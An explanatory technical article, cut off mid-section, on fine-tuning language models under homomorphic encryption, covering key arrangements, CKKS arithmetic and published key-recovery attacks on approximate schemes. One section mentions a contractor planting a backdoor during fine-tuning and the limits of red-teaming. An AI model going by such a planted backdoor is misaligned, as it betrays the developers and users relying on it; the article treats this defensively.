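# Fine-tuning a model under homomorphic encryption when the fine-tuning party may not see the weights

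## The parties, their secrets and the four guarantees

Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data it cannot read. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does better at a particular task. Since 2024, researchers have combined the two so that a server can fine-tune a small language model on encrypted examples without ever seeing the examples. What such a system protects depends on who the parties are, what each wants to hide, and who holds the decryption key.

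Suppose a hospital wants a language model adapted to its patient records, but may not send the records out. The model belongs to a company, the developer, which sells access over the internet and keeps the model on its own machines. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) opens with a simpler case, in which a hospital wants a cloud service to predict which patients will be readmitted, but regulations forbid it to reveal their files. Fine-tuning gives both sides something to lose, and *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) describes a data owner that cannot share its labelled examples and a model owner that cannot share its model. According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), practitioners often give up on the proprietary model, fine-tune an open one on their own machines and accept lower quality.

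Xiao and colleagues proposed a method that uses no encryption. The developer gives the hospital a few layers from the two ends of the model, together with a weakened stand-in for the middle, made by dropping layers. The hospital trains the end layers against the stand-in and returns them, and the developer plugs them into the full model. On OpenBookQA, a test of science questions, this raised the GPT2-XL model's score from 23.0% to 28.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.0%. The hospital's own copy, with the stand-in in the middle, scored only 24.0%. That gap protects the developer, but on SciQ, another science test, the copy scored 92.7% and the full model 93.2%, so a hospital with that task could simply have kept its copy. The developer also gives away some real layers and gets back layers shaped by the patient records. Nobody can say how much leaks in either direction, whereas cryptography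 can offer a provable limit on leakage.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists of matrices of numbers called weights. Text enters as rows of numbers, one row for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer multiplies the rows by its weight matrices, applies non-linear functions and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, depend on both the text and the weights, so the hospital and the developer both have reason to care who sees them.

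During training, a program compares the model's output with the desired answer and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. These values are the gradients, and the program uses them to adjust the weights to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this process on new examples, starting from the base model's trained weights.

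Changing every weight takes a lot of computation, so most encrypted systems instead use low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). The original matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, which together form the adapter. The layer then uses W + AB instead of W. (Hu and colleagues write BA because they multiply from the other side.) If W is d_in by d_out, then A is d_in by r and B is r by d_out, where the rank r is a small number that the user picks. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so AB is zero at first and the model initially behaves exactly as the base model does.

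If W is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, it contains 4,194,304 numbers. At rank 8, A and B each contain 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 numbers, so training changes 32,768 numbers, one for every 128 in W. These sizes are realistic. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) used this width and rank with Llama-3.2-1B, an open model of about a billion weights, in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a fine-tuning run has to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

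*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. A hospital's set of labelled notes would probably be small enough for an adapter to match full fine-tuning.

An adapter is a correction to W, so a hospital that receives A and B but not W cannot run the fine-tuned model. It still has to send its queries to someone who can compute with W.

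### Homomorphic encryption as four operations

Seen from outside, a homomorphic scheme consists of four algorithms, which *HE-PIM* (2026) lists as KeyGen, Enc, Eval and Dec. Key generation produces the keys. Encryption turns a readable message m into a ciphertext, evaluation applies a function f to ciphertexts, and decryption recovers a readable result. The defining property is

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(m))) ≈ f(m)

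If you encrypt a message, have someone else compute on the ciphertext and then decrypt the result, you get approximately what the computation would have given on the message itself. The formula uses ≈ because CKKS, the scheme most encrypted machine learning uses, works with approximate numbers.

Homomorphic encryption uses three keys, which different parties can hold. *Post-Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) defines the public key as the one that encrypts, the secret key as the one that decrypts, and the evaluation key as the one that permits computation. A server with only the public and evaluation keys can run any amount of computation on the hospital's ciphertexts but cannot read the data or the results.

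Several consequences of this interface matter for fine-tuning:

- Whatever a server computes from a ciphertext is again a ciphertext under the same key. If the examples are encrypted, the activations, the gradients and the trained adapter come out encrypted as well, and the holder of the secret key can open any of them that reaches it.
- Evaluation accepts a mixture of encrypted and ordinary numbers. A server can multiply encrypted activations by weights that it holds in the clear, and the other way round.
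- The party that computes is blind. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, point out that a server working on ciphertexts cannot inspect a value, compare two values or choose its next step according to one. It cannot read off a test score either.
- Nothing in the four operations shows which function the server applied. A decrypted result looks the same whether the server computed f or something else. The draft general standard on fully homomorphic encryption from the standards body ISO places verification of the function outside its scope.

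### Customer or contractor

The fine-tuning party is whoever runs or steers the fine-tuning, and "untrusted" can mean quite different things depending on who that is.

The fine-tuning party may be a customer who brings the data. In the example this is the hospital, whose staff pick the records, write the labels and set the number of training steps, so there is no point in hiding the records from them. The developer worries that the hospital will take the weights, or will train the model into something the developer would never have sold.

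The fine-tuning party may instead be a contractor that supplies the computers, such as a cloud company. The contractor owns neither the records nor the weights, and the owners of both want to keep it from reading either. They also depend on it to do the work they pay for.

Published systems rarely involve exactly these parties. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the first system to fine-tune the inner layers of a transformer, the standard design of language models, under homomorphic encryption alone. Its server belongs to the model provider, which may see its own weights. Frery and colleagues send the heavy arithmetic to outside machines, but they assume that the base weights are public. Having an outside party fine-tune a model whose weights are secret is harder than either case, and a proof written for one of those cases does not automatically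 cover it.

A threat model also specifies how far the untrusted party may misbehave. An honest-but-curious party (also called semi-honest) follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A malicious party may also depart from the protocol. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for running neural networks on encrypted inputs, excludes active attacks, such as tampering with messages, from its threat model. An honest-but-curious contractor would run all the agreed training steps and keep a copy of every ciphertext to study. A malicious one might run a tenth of the steps and bill for all of them, or add its own training examples.

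The usual assumption in this field is that the parties are honest but curious. This still leaves a party free to choose its own inputs. For example, *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a data owner who adds public sentences to its training batches just to see how the hidden adapter responds. But the assumption excludes some very simple attacks. In the system of Kanpak and colleagues, a group of clients decrypts results that a server presents to them. A cheating server could present a piece of the secret model instead, and the clients could not tell the difference, so the security proof has to assume that the server does not do this.

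### Four guarantees

"Secure fine-tuning" can refer to any of four things, and a system can provide one of them without the others.

Secrecy of the data means that nobody except the data owner learns the training examples by taking part in the fine-tuning. Labels count as data, as do activations and gradients, since they derive from the examples. Cryptographers define "learns nothing" precisely with a simulator, an efficient program that produces a fake record of the protocol. In the definition that Xie and colleagues use for *VeilTune*, a protocol keeps the data from the model's owner if a simulator, given only the owner's starting adapter, the finished adapter and a short list of admitted leaks, can produce a record that no efficient test distinguishes from the real one. The model's owner could have produced such a record without the data owner's help, so it learns nothing new from the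 real record. The admitted leaks include the length of each training text. The definition assumes that the model's owner receives the finished adapter, and it doesn't cover what someone might infer about the examples from that adapter.

The same definition applies to secrecy of the weights, with the roles exchanged, but it must specify which weights are secret. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a protocol for a model developer and a data owner who compute jointly, lists the developer's parameters and the fine-tuned parameters as separate secrets. These can have different owners. The base weights belong to the developer, but the adapter may belong either to the hospital, whose records it was trained on, or to the developer, who plans to sell it as a service. The base model is public in both *VeilTune* and the system of Frery and colleagues, but the adapter is the provider's secret in *VeilTune* and the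 data owner's secret in the other system.

Correctness of the computation means that the result is what the agreed procedure would have produced. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say a client would have to verify that the provider started from a base model whose hash (a short fingerprint of the file) the client already trusts, and that it ran the agreed number of steps on the agreed dataset with the agreed settings. This guarantee protects the client from a provider that might save money with a cheaper procedure or plant something in the model. Secret weights make such cheating harder to detect because the client cannot inspect the model.

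Control over the model's behaviour means that fine-tuning changes what the model does in use only in ways the developer and the hospital have accepted. Neither wants it to remove safeguards, for instance, or to install a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger its author chose. A correct computation does not guarantee this, because if someone has doctored the training examples, a contractor who carries out every step faithfully will still produce a bad model. Good behaviour in tests also does not prove that the computation was correct. Jin and colleagues note that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, covers only the threats the testers know of and cannot show that the provider followed the contract.

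*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a related, earlier scheme. It uses "structured transparency" for systems that enforce a chosen rule about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. It divides this into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. Input privacy is the envelope, which lets the post office carry a message without reading it. Output privacy corresponds to the writer leaving sensitive things out of the letter. A signature provides input verification by showing where the letter came from, and a wax seal provides output verification by showing that nobody has tampered with it. Flow governance, which concerns who has authority over the whole process, corresponds to shipping the letter in a safe to which only the recipient knows the combination. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing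 Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) later applied the scheme to the oversight of AI. One benefit there is that a small organisation could audit information it has no access to.

In these terms, the records and the weights are both inputs, and keeping them secret during fine-tuning is input privacy. Output privacy covers what the finished adapter reveals about the records. Correctness falls under output verification. Control over behaviour fits less well. The closest term is flow governance, but a model can pick up a backdoor even when all information flows follow the rules.

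### Four arrangements of keys and data

Homomorphic encryption can enter the fine-tuning in four ways, which differ in who generates the keys and what they encrypt.

In the data-encrypted arrangement, the data owner encrypts its examples and a server that holds the unencrypted base weights does all the training. Rho and colleagues built their system this way, and *Felid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a faster version with the same set-up. The server computes the loss and the updates on ciphertexts, stores the adapter encrypted under the data owner's key, and later returns encrypted predictions. The data owner does need one part of the model unencrypted, the embedding layer, which turns tokens into rows of numbers. It runs this layer on its own machine before encrypting anything.

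The split arrangement comes from Frery and colleagues. The server only multiplies encrypted activations by the base weights. The data owner decrypts each product, adds the adapter's contribution, applies the non-linear functions, re-encrypts the result and sends it to the server for the next layer. Gradients travel the same way in the backward pass, and the adapter never leaves the data owner's machine. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) uses a similar split to run an already trained model on genetic data, with the weights kept on the server.

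The weight-encrypted arrangement reverses the roles. The developer encrypts the weights under its own key and gives them to the party that will compute. *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed this for already trained networks, which a company could then distribute to machines it does not trust. In fine-tuning, the adapter would become a ciphertext at the first update because the gradients depend on encrypted weights. A customer fine-tuning on its own records could leave them unencrypted. If a contractor did the fine-tuning, the data owner would first have to encrypt the records under the developer's public key.

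In the joint-key arrangement, no single party can decrypt. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) has the model's owner and the data owner create the keys together and send encrypted weights and inputs to a server. The output goes to an agreed user, who may decrypt it through a protocol using shares of the secret key. Kanpak and colleagues spread the shares over many clients and require a quorum for every decryption. Theirs is a partial case, because the base model is public and each client trains its own adapter without encryption and keeps it. The clients encrypt only their changes to the model's last layer. The server merges these changes, and a client who sends a query gets back a single label.

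The table gives each arrangement in its plain form, with the base weights as the developer's secret.

| Arrangement | Who holds the decryption key | What is encrypted | Who sees which decrypted values | Who receives the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-encrypted | Data owner | Examples, activations, gradients, adapter. The server has the base weights in the clear. | Data owner: the predictions | The server, as a ciphertext under the data owner's key |
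| Split | Data owner | Activations and gradients while the server works on them. The server has the base weights in the clear. | Data owner: every product with the base weights, layer by layer | Data owner, in the clear |
| Weight-encrypted | Developer | Base weights and everything computed from them, including the adapter. A contractor also gets the examples encrypted. | Developer: whatever the fine-tuning party sends back | Fine-tuning party, as a ciphertext that the developer can open |
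| Joint-key | Developer and data owner, or a larger group, in shares | Base weights, examples, activations, gradients, adapter | Whichever party the share-holders agree to open a value for | Whichever party the share-holders agree on; until then it stays a ciphertext on the server |

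## How encryption hides the data, and what its security rests on

All four arrangements need a server that can add and multiply numbers it cannot read. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by hiding each number behind a random mask and a small random error. The following example uses numbers small enough to check by hand.

### A ciphertext worked by hand

Let the hospital's secret key be s = 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 1,000, so that only the remainder after division by 1,000 counts. To encrypt a number m, the hospital picks a random number a and a small random error e, computes

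b = a·s + 100·m + e (mod 1,000)

and sends the pair (a, b). The product a·s is the mask. The factor 100, called the scale, keeps the message well clear of the error.

With m = 2, a = 123 and e = 1, b = 861 + 200 + 1 = 1,062, which reduces to 62, so the ciphertext is (123, 62). With m = 3, a = 456 and e = 2, b = 3,192 + 300 + 2 = 3,494, which reduces to 494, so the ciphertext is (456, 494). The server adds the two pairs and gets (579, 556). To decrypt, the hospital subtracts the mask, 579 × 7, from 556 to get −3,497, then adds 4,000 to get 503, where the 3 is the sum of the two errors. It divides by the scale and rounds to get 5.

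The server can also multiply a ciphertext by an unencrypted number, such as a base weight it holds. Three times (123, 62) is (369, 186), which decrypts to 603, or 6 with an error of 3. The error has tripled along with the message, and once the error passes 50, the hospital will read the wrong number.

Without the errors, anyone who knew one message and its ciphertext could solve a·s = b − 100·m for the key s. The errors make each of these equations only approximate. A server could still break this toy scheme by trying all 1,000 keys, but in a real scheme the key is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves too many keys to try. The usual way to solve equations with that many unknowns is to add and subtract multiples of the equations until only one unknown remains, but this makes the errors grow until the answer can't be recovered.

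Finding the key from such equations is called the learning-with-errors (LWE) problem. Regev's *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2009) showed that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest non-zero vector in any lattice, even the hardest one. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The fast algorithms known at the time gave only very rough estimates of this length.

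### Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext

CKKS, named after its designers Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, replaces the single numbers with polynomials, so that one ciphertext can hold thousands of values. A polynomial can store a list of numbers as its values at agreed points. For example, 3 − x equals 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = −1, so it stores the pair (2, 4), and 3 + 2x stores (5, 1). Their sum, 6 + x, stores (7, 5). Their product is 9 + 3x − 2x². Since x² = 1 at both points, this simplifies to 7 + 3x, which stores (10, 4), so one polynomial multiplication multiplies both pairs of entries.

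CKKS uses polynomials with N coefficients, where N is a power of two, and evaluates them at complex numbers for which x^N = −1. Replacing x^N with −1 keeps every product to N coefficients. These polynomials form a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree N, and learning with errors over this ring is called Ring-LWE. Each ciphertext holds up to N/2 numbers, in positions called slots.

Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, ran CKKS with N = 65,536 and a modulus about 350 bits long. With these parameters, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up about 5.7 megabytes, roughly 44 times what the same numbers need in ordinary 32-bit form.

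Besides encryption and decryption, CKKS offers three operations: addition, multiplication and rotation (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, 2026). Addition and multiplication work slot by slot. Rotation shifts every number by a chosen number of slots. In the small example, replacing x with −x turns 3 − x into 3 + x, which stores the same numbers in the other order, (4, 2). CKKS rotations use similar substitutions.

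Servers need rotations because multiplying a row by a matrix means adding products that sit in different slots. To add four slots, a server rotates the ciphertext by one place and adds it to the original. It then rotates that sum by two places and adds it to the unrotated sum, which leaves the total in every slot.

### Multiplication, levels and bootstrapping

Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder than multiplying one by a known number. The product of the unmasked values is (b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s), which contains s², and a pair (a, b) cannot represent an s² term. The server uses the evaluation key, which contains s² in encrypted form, to turn the product back into an ordinary pair. This step, called key switching, is slow, and rotations need it too.

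The scale also limits how many multiplications a given modulus allows. Without their masks, the two toy ciphertexts hold 201 and 302, whose product is 60,702. Both factors have a scale of 100, so the product has a scale of 10,000 and stands for 6.0702. A modulus of 1,000 would reduce the product to 702, so the hospital has to start with a larger one, say 1,000,000. After the multiplication, the server divides the ciphertext and the modulus by 100. The value becomes 607 and the scale returns to 100, but the modulus falls to 10,000. Multiplying by 201 again would give 122,007, which exceeds that modulus.

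A ciphertext's level is the number of such divisions it can still undergo. A 350-bit modulus with a 40-bit scale allows about eight multiplications in a row. A larger modulus allows more, but at a given N it makes the encryption easier to break, so a deeper computation needs a larger N, which slows the arithmetic.

When the levels run out, the server has to bootstrap. It first treats the exhausted ciphertext as one with a much larger modulus. If the server reads (579, 556) modulo 1,000,000, the hidden value changes from 503 to −3,497, which is 503 minus four times the old modulus. The server then has to remove the unwanted −4,000 without seeing it, by calculating a remainder on the encrypted value. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server uses a polynomial that approximates the remainder within a limited range. The resulting ciphertext holds approximately the same message and has levels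 available for further computation.

According to Lim and colleagues, bootstrapping is often the most computationally demanding part of running a language model on encrypted text. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports passing 128 encrypted tokens through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, in just over six minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

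Unlike older, exact schemes, CKKS leaves a small error in the decrypted result. If 5 is stored as 503, at a scale of 100 with an error of 3, an exact scheme rounds it back to 5, while CKKS returns 5.03. The application has to tolerate this inaccuracy, as it already does with measurement noise and floating-point rounding. Accepting the error allows a smaller scale, slower error growth and less bootstrapping. CKKS suits machine learning, which tolerates small errors well.

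### Semantic security as a game

Cryptographers define what it means for ciphertexts to reveal nothing through a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee generates the keys and gives the attacker the public key and the evaluation key.
2. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, for instance two patient records.
3. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the ciphertext.
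4. The attacker computes whatever it likes in a realistic amount of time and guesses which message the ciphertext contains.

Suppose an attacker picks two records and receives an encryption of one of them. A scheme is semantically secure, or IND-CPA secure, if no efficient attacker can identify the encrypted record noticeably better than by chance. Encryption must be random, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt both records and compare the results with the ciphertext it received. The guarantee extends to everything a server computes from the ciphertext, since the attacker could have computed it too.

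CKKS meets this definition if Ring-LWE is hard. But the attacker in the game never sees a decrypted result, which a real server sometimes does, and cannot submit its own ciphertexts for decryption. *CKKS security*, a note on GitHub, warns that an attacker who could submit ciphertexts would typically learn the key. In the toy scheme, a server that sent the hospital (1, 0) and learned the decrypted answer, −7, would immediately know the key.

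The game also does not protect the function the server applies. A hospital that sent (123, 62) and got back (369, 186) can tell that the weight was 3. Lengths and running times also stay visible, and Fan and colleagues treat prompt length and running time as public.

### How a decrypted result can expose the key

Suppose the hospital decrypts (579, 556) and tells the server that the answer is 5.03, perhaps because the server needs a score to decide when to stop training. The server now knows that 556 − 579·s leaves 503 when divided by 1,000, so 579·s leaves 53. Since 579 × 19 = 11,001, which leaves 1, the server can find s by multiplying 53 by 19. The result is 1,007, which leaves 7, so s = 7. The server now has the key and can read every record the hospital has encrypted under it.

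The extra .03 made this possible. If the hospital had answered 5, the server would have worked with 56 instead of 53 and gotten the wrong result, 64.

Li and Micciancio showed that the same calculation works against real CKKS. The attacker needs only a ciphertext and its approximate decryption, and doesn't tamper with anything, so an honest-but-curious server can carry out the attack. For the usual kinds of modulus, a single ciphertext is enough. The attacker sees the decoded list of numbers, not the polynomial that decryption produced, so it encodes the list again and rounds. This recovers the polynomial exactly if the floating-point error in each coefficient is below one half.

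Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four widely used libraries, HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, which computed variances, logistic functions and exponentials on encrypted data. They ran it 100 times for each setting, and in most settings it found the key every time. Each run took between several seconds and a minute, mostly spent generating keys and doing the encrypted computation. The attack failed at extreme settings with very large encrypted values, where rounding errors hid the polynomial. For these cases, they described a second attack that is efficient in theory, but they did not run it because existing software could not handle lattices that large.

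The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and CKKS satisfies semantic security, but that definition is too weak for a scheme with approximate results. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger one, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker may also ask for decryptions of honestly computed ciphertexts whose results it should already know. If the scheme is exact, the attacker learns nothing new from these decryptions, since it could have worked out 2 + 3 = 5 by itself, but with CKKS it learns the error, which depends on the key.

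Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) responded with *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, which discusses which applications are vulnerable to the attack. If only the data owner sees the results, an attacker doesn't have the decrypted values that the attack requires. *mmFHE* (2026), a system for processing radar data in the cloud, relies on this argument, since all decryption happens on the client's device.

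The same defence covers the data-encrypted and split arrangements as long as the data owner keeps every decrypted value to itself. It fails if the owner reports a loss value to the server, or decrypts the finished adapter and hands it over. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a similar risk when several data owners pool their records under one key, because an owner who receives the decrypted model may be able to recover the key and read everyone else's records.

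The weight-encrypted arrangement is riskier because the fine-tuning party needs the developer to decrypt anything it wants to read. If the developer returns even one raw CKKS result, the fine-tuning party has both the ciphertext and its approximate decryption, and may be able to compute the key that protects the whole model. The joint-key arrangement has the same weakness whenever the key-holders decrypt a result for someone who has seen the ciphertext.

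### Adding noise before sharing a result

The obvious remedy is noise flooding, in which the key-holder hides the revealing error by adding larger, fresh random noise to each decrypted result before releasing it. In the toy scheme, the hospital might add −25 to 503 and announce 4.78. The server would then compute 78 × 19 = 1,482 and get 482 instead of 7.

According to Stehlé (2024), in *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, the key-holder should first bound the error for every possible input, then add noise at least 2^(λ/2) times that bound, where λ is the security level in bits. At the common level of 128 bits, this factor is 2^64, so the computation has to carry about 19 more decimal digits than the answer needs.

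Stehlé also gives an example of how adding less noise can reveal the data. A server adds the squares of one half of a list and subtracts the squares of the other half. A list of zeros and a list of ones both give 0, but the ones produce a larger error, because the error in a product grows with the numbers multiplied. If the added noise doesn't hide this difference, the server can tell the two lists apart.

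The noise must also grow with the number of results released, since each one gives the attacker a little more information. Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, proved with a computer-checked proof how fast. If an attacker sees k decryptions, each with n coordinates, its chance of winning the IND-CPA-D game is at most the bound for ordinary semantic security plus

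√(k·n) / (2γ)

where γ is the width of the noise relative to the bound on the error. A simpler argument, which adds up the risks one decryption at a time, gives k·√n / (2γ). The difference matters for fine-tuning, where a data owner might release a score after every training step. For 10,000 releases, the simpler bound calls for 10,000 times as much noise as a single release, and the sharper bound for only 100 times as much. This saves two decimal digits of precision.

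The proof assumes that the decryption error never exceeds its stated bound. Lee and colleagues did not verify any concrete set of CKKS parameters, and bounding the error has been the difficult part in practice.

### Wrong error estimates and exact schemes

Parameters chosen for the largest possible error are slow, so libraries often estimate a typical error instead. A common estimate assumes that the errors in two ciphertexts are independent and therefore partly cancel. But a server can add a ciphertext to itself. Adding (123, 62) to itself doubles the error from 1 to 2, and repeating this makes it 4, then 8. After k doublings the error has grown by a factor of 2^k, while the estimated growth is only a factor of 2^(k/2).

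This kind of mistake can break exact schemes too. Stehlé reports an attack on one such scheme, BFV, in OpenFHE, a widely used open-source library. OpenFHE used a more cautious rule for adding errors but applied it wrongly to repeated additions. After 44 doublings of an encrypted zero, the library calculated the chance of a wrong decryption as about 2^-227, but the decryption was wrong and revealed the original error, and with it the key. The attack used only additions and took no noticeable time.

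Li and Micciancio proved that exact schemes are safe when others see the results, but their proof holds only if decryption is practically always correct. Stehlé found that most libraries allowed failure rates between 2^-15 and 2^-50. Each failure reveals to an attacker that the error, which depends on the key, was unusually large. CKKS bootstrapping can leak in a similar way when the unwanted multiple of the modulus falls outside the range of the polynomial that should remove it.

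The attacker doesn't need to see the result in such cases. The attack works if the data owner complains that the output makes no sense and asks the server to run the job again. Some of these attacks are far from practical. Stehlé estimated that one on the default settings of TFHE-rs, another exact library, would take about 2^16 years of processor time.

Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) wrote that there was "a lot of confusion" about how to set up CKKS securely. They proposed that users declare in advance which computation they will run, so that the parameters and noise fit that computation and the software can check that nobody runs a different one. As of October 2026, the main software did not yet include this framework. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), OpenFHE version 1.5.1 lacks it. The examples in that work use the library's default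 mode, with no claim of IND-CPA-D security.

Developers who want to share CKKS results therefore still have to match the noise to their exact computation and number of releases themselves. Fine-tuning makes this awkward because, if the training scores decide how long the run continues, someone has to release those scores, and nobody knows the full computation when choosing the parameters.

### The lattice results of November 2026

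Careful handling of decrypted results protects the data only as long as Ring-LWE is hard. Lattice theory supports this assumption, but practical systems go beyond what the theory covers. Li and Micciancio note that many systems use keys whose coefficients are only −1, 0 or 1 for speed. No efficient attack on such keys is known, but the theoretical argument for their security is weaker. Often most of the coefficients are zero, and *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and new benchmarks for sparse LWE* (2025) compares attacks on these sparse keys. Engineers therefore choose parameters by estimating how much computation the best known attack would take, and a better attack can change the estimates.

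The ring's structure gives an attacker something extra to exploit. For example, a quantum computer could break the first fully homomorphic scheme, which Craig Gentry published in 2009, in polynomial time when the scheme uses power-of-two cyclotomic rings (cr.yp.to blog, 2026). That attack doesn't carry over to Ring-LWE, the problem on which CKKS's security rests.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that does apply to some versions of Ring-LWE. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the attack. It works on module lattices, which are lattices built from blocks of polynomials. The number of blocks is the rank k, and the degree n of the ring sets the size of each block. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel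 of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time for power-of-two cyclotomic rings as

n^(poly(k)·log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), which cryptographers call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers in the theoretical sense.

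The formula can't be used to estimate how many operations the attack needs at any particular size, because it leaves out constants that can be enormous. The panel found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two lattice-based standards from the US standards agency NIST that use n = 256. Putting n = 256 into n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, gives only 2^64. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations than the new one and are still far from feasible. The panel expects improvements to the new algorithm soon, but it is unclear whether they will ever make these standards easier to attack.

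CKKS relies on the same family of problems. It commonly uses rank one, with a single polynomial as its key, and gains both security and room for computation by raising n. This favours the new algorithm, whose speed-up applies as n grows. ML-KEM instead reaches higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping n at 256. Li and Micciancio's tests of CKKS use a degree of 65,536, which is 256 times that of ML-KEM. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, writes that the attack needs an "extremely large degree", well beyond the 256 to 1,024 used in the standards, but does not say whether 65,536 would qualify. Ryan adds that the size of the modulus and of the errors also strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, and CKKS uses much larger moduli than ML-KEM.

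By early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an estimate for the parameters that homomorphic encryption uses. The known results therefore don't show that CKKS is broken, but the panel's figures for ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't show that CKKS is as hard to break as they are. An earlier scare suggests that the difficulty can differ. In 2024 a researcher claimed to have a quantum algorithm for LWE, but later withdrew the claim. According to *The Paper*, a thread on OpenFHE's forum at the time, CKKS came closer to the parameters supposedly at risk than ML-KEM's forerunner Kyber did.

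The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any computer needs to solve certain logic problems. Their running time is slightly subexponential, meaning it grows only a little more slowly than an exponential. The panel doesn't estimate how much computation they would need at any practical size. Because they run on ordinary computers, a large improvement to them would be a more immediate threat than the quantum algorithm.

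Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without ring structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security. Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on these lattices and accept larger keys. CKKS would lose more from the change, because it uses the ring to pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and multiply them all at once.

Changing the scheme later would also not protect ciphertexts that have already left the hospital. A contractor that keeps a copy of the encrypted records can wait for a better attack, and patient records may stay sensitive for decades. The developer takes the same risk with its base weights in the weight-encrypted arrangement, though a model will probably lose its commercial value long before patient records stop being sensitive.

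## Training an adapter on encrypted data, step by step

A server that can only add, multiply and rotate encrypted lists has to build a whole training step out of those operations. In the data-encrypted arrangement, the hospital holds the key and the server has the base weights in the clear. A step then runs like this:

1. The hospital uses the embedding layer on its own machine to turn each record into rows of numbers.
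2. It encrypts the rows and the labels and sends them to the server.
3. The server passes the encrypted rows through the layers of the model and gets an encrypted prediction. This is the forward pass.
4. It compares the encrypted prediction with the encrypted label.
5. It works back through the layers to calculate encrypted gradients for A and B. This is the backward pass.
6. It uses the gradients to update A and B, which from then on exist only as ciphertexts.

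The hospital can go offline after the second step, and the server repeats the remaining steps for the agreed number of rounds. In the system of Rho and colleagues, a record has 128 tokens and each token becomes a row of 768 numbers. These 98,304 numbers exactly fill three ciphertexts of 32,768 slots each.

### Why the adapter formula saves time

Most of the forward pass consists of multiplying the activations X by weight matrices. In a layer with an adapter, the server can do this in two ways:

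X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B

The expressions X(W + AB) and XW + (XA)B give the same result. To compute the first, the server adds the encrypted product AB to W, which produces an encrypted matrix as large as W, and then multiplies the encrypted X by it. In the second, XW multiplies a ciphertext by ordinary numbers. Only XA and (XA)B multiply ciphertexts by each other, and these products are small because A has only r columns.

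Rho and colleagues used matrices of 768 by 768 and an adapter of rank 2. For 128 tokens, XW takes about 75.5 million multiplications of single numbers, while XA and (XA)B together take 393,216. The order matters too, because multiplying A by B first would again leave the server with an encrypted 768 by 768 matrix.

Rho and colleagues measured the difference on a GPU. Multiplying encrypted activations by a 768 × 768 matrix took 0.275 seconds when the matrix was unencrypted and 1.259 seconds when it was encrypted. Multiplying two ciphertexts took six times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers, because it requires key switching. Rotating a ciphertext took 24 times as long as rotating an unencrypted list, and a server that multiplies two encrypted matrices has to rotate both in encrypted form.

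In ordinary training, adapters mainly save memory. Here they also let the server keep the base weights in plaintext. If the server fine-tuned all of W, the first update would turn W into a ciphertext, and every large multiplication after that would be between two ciphertexts, which is slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext.

### Replacing softmax

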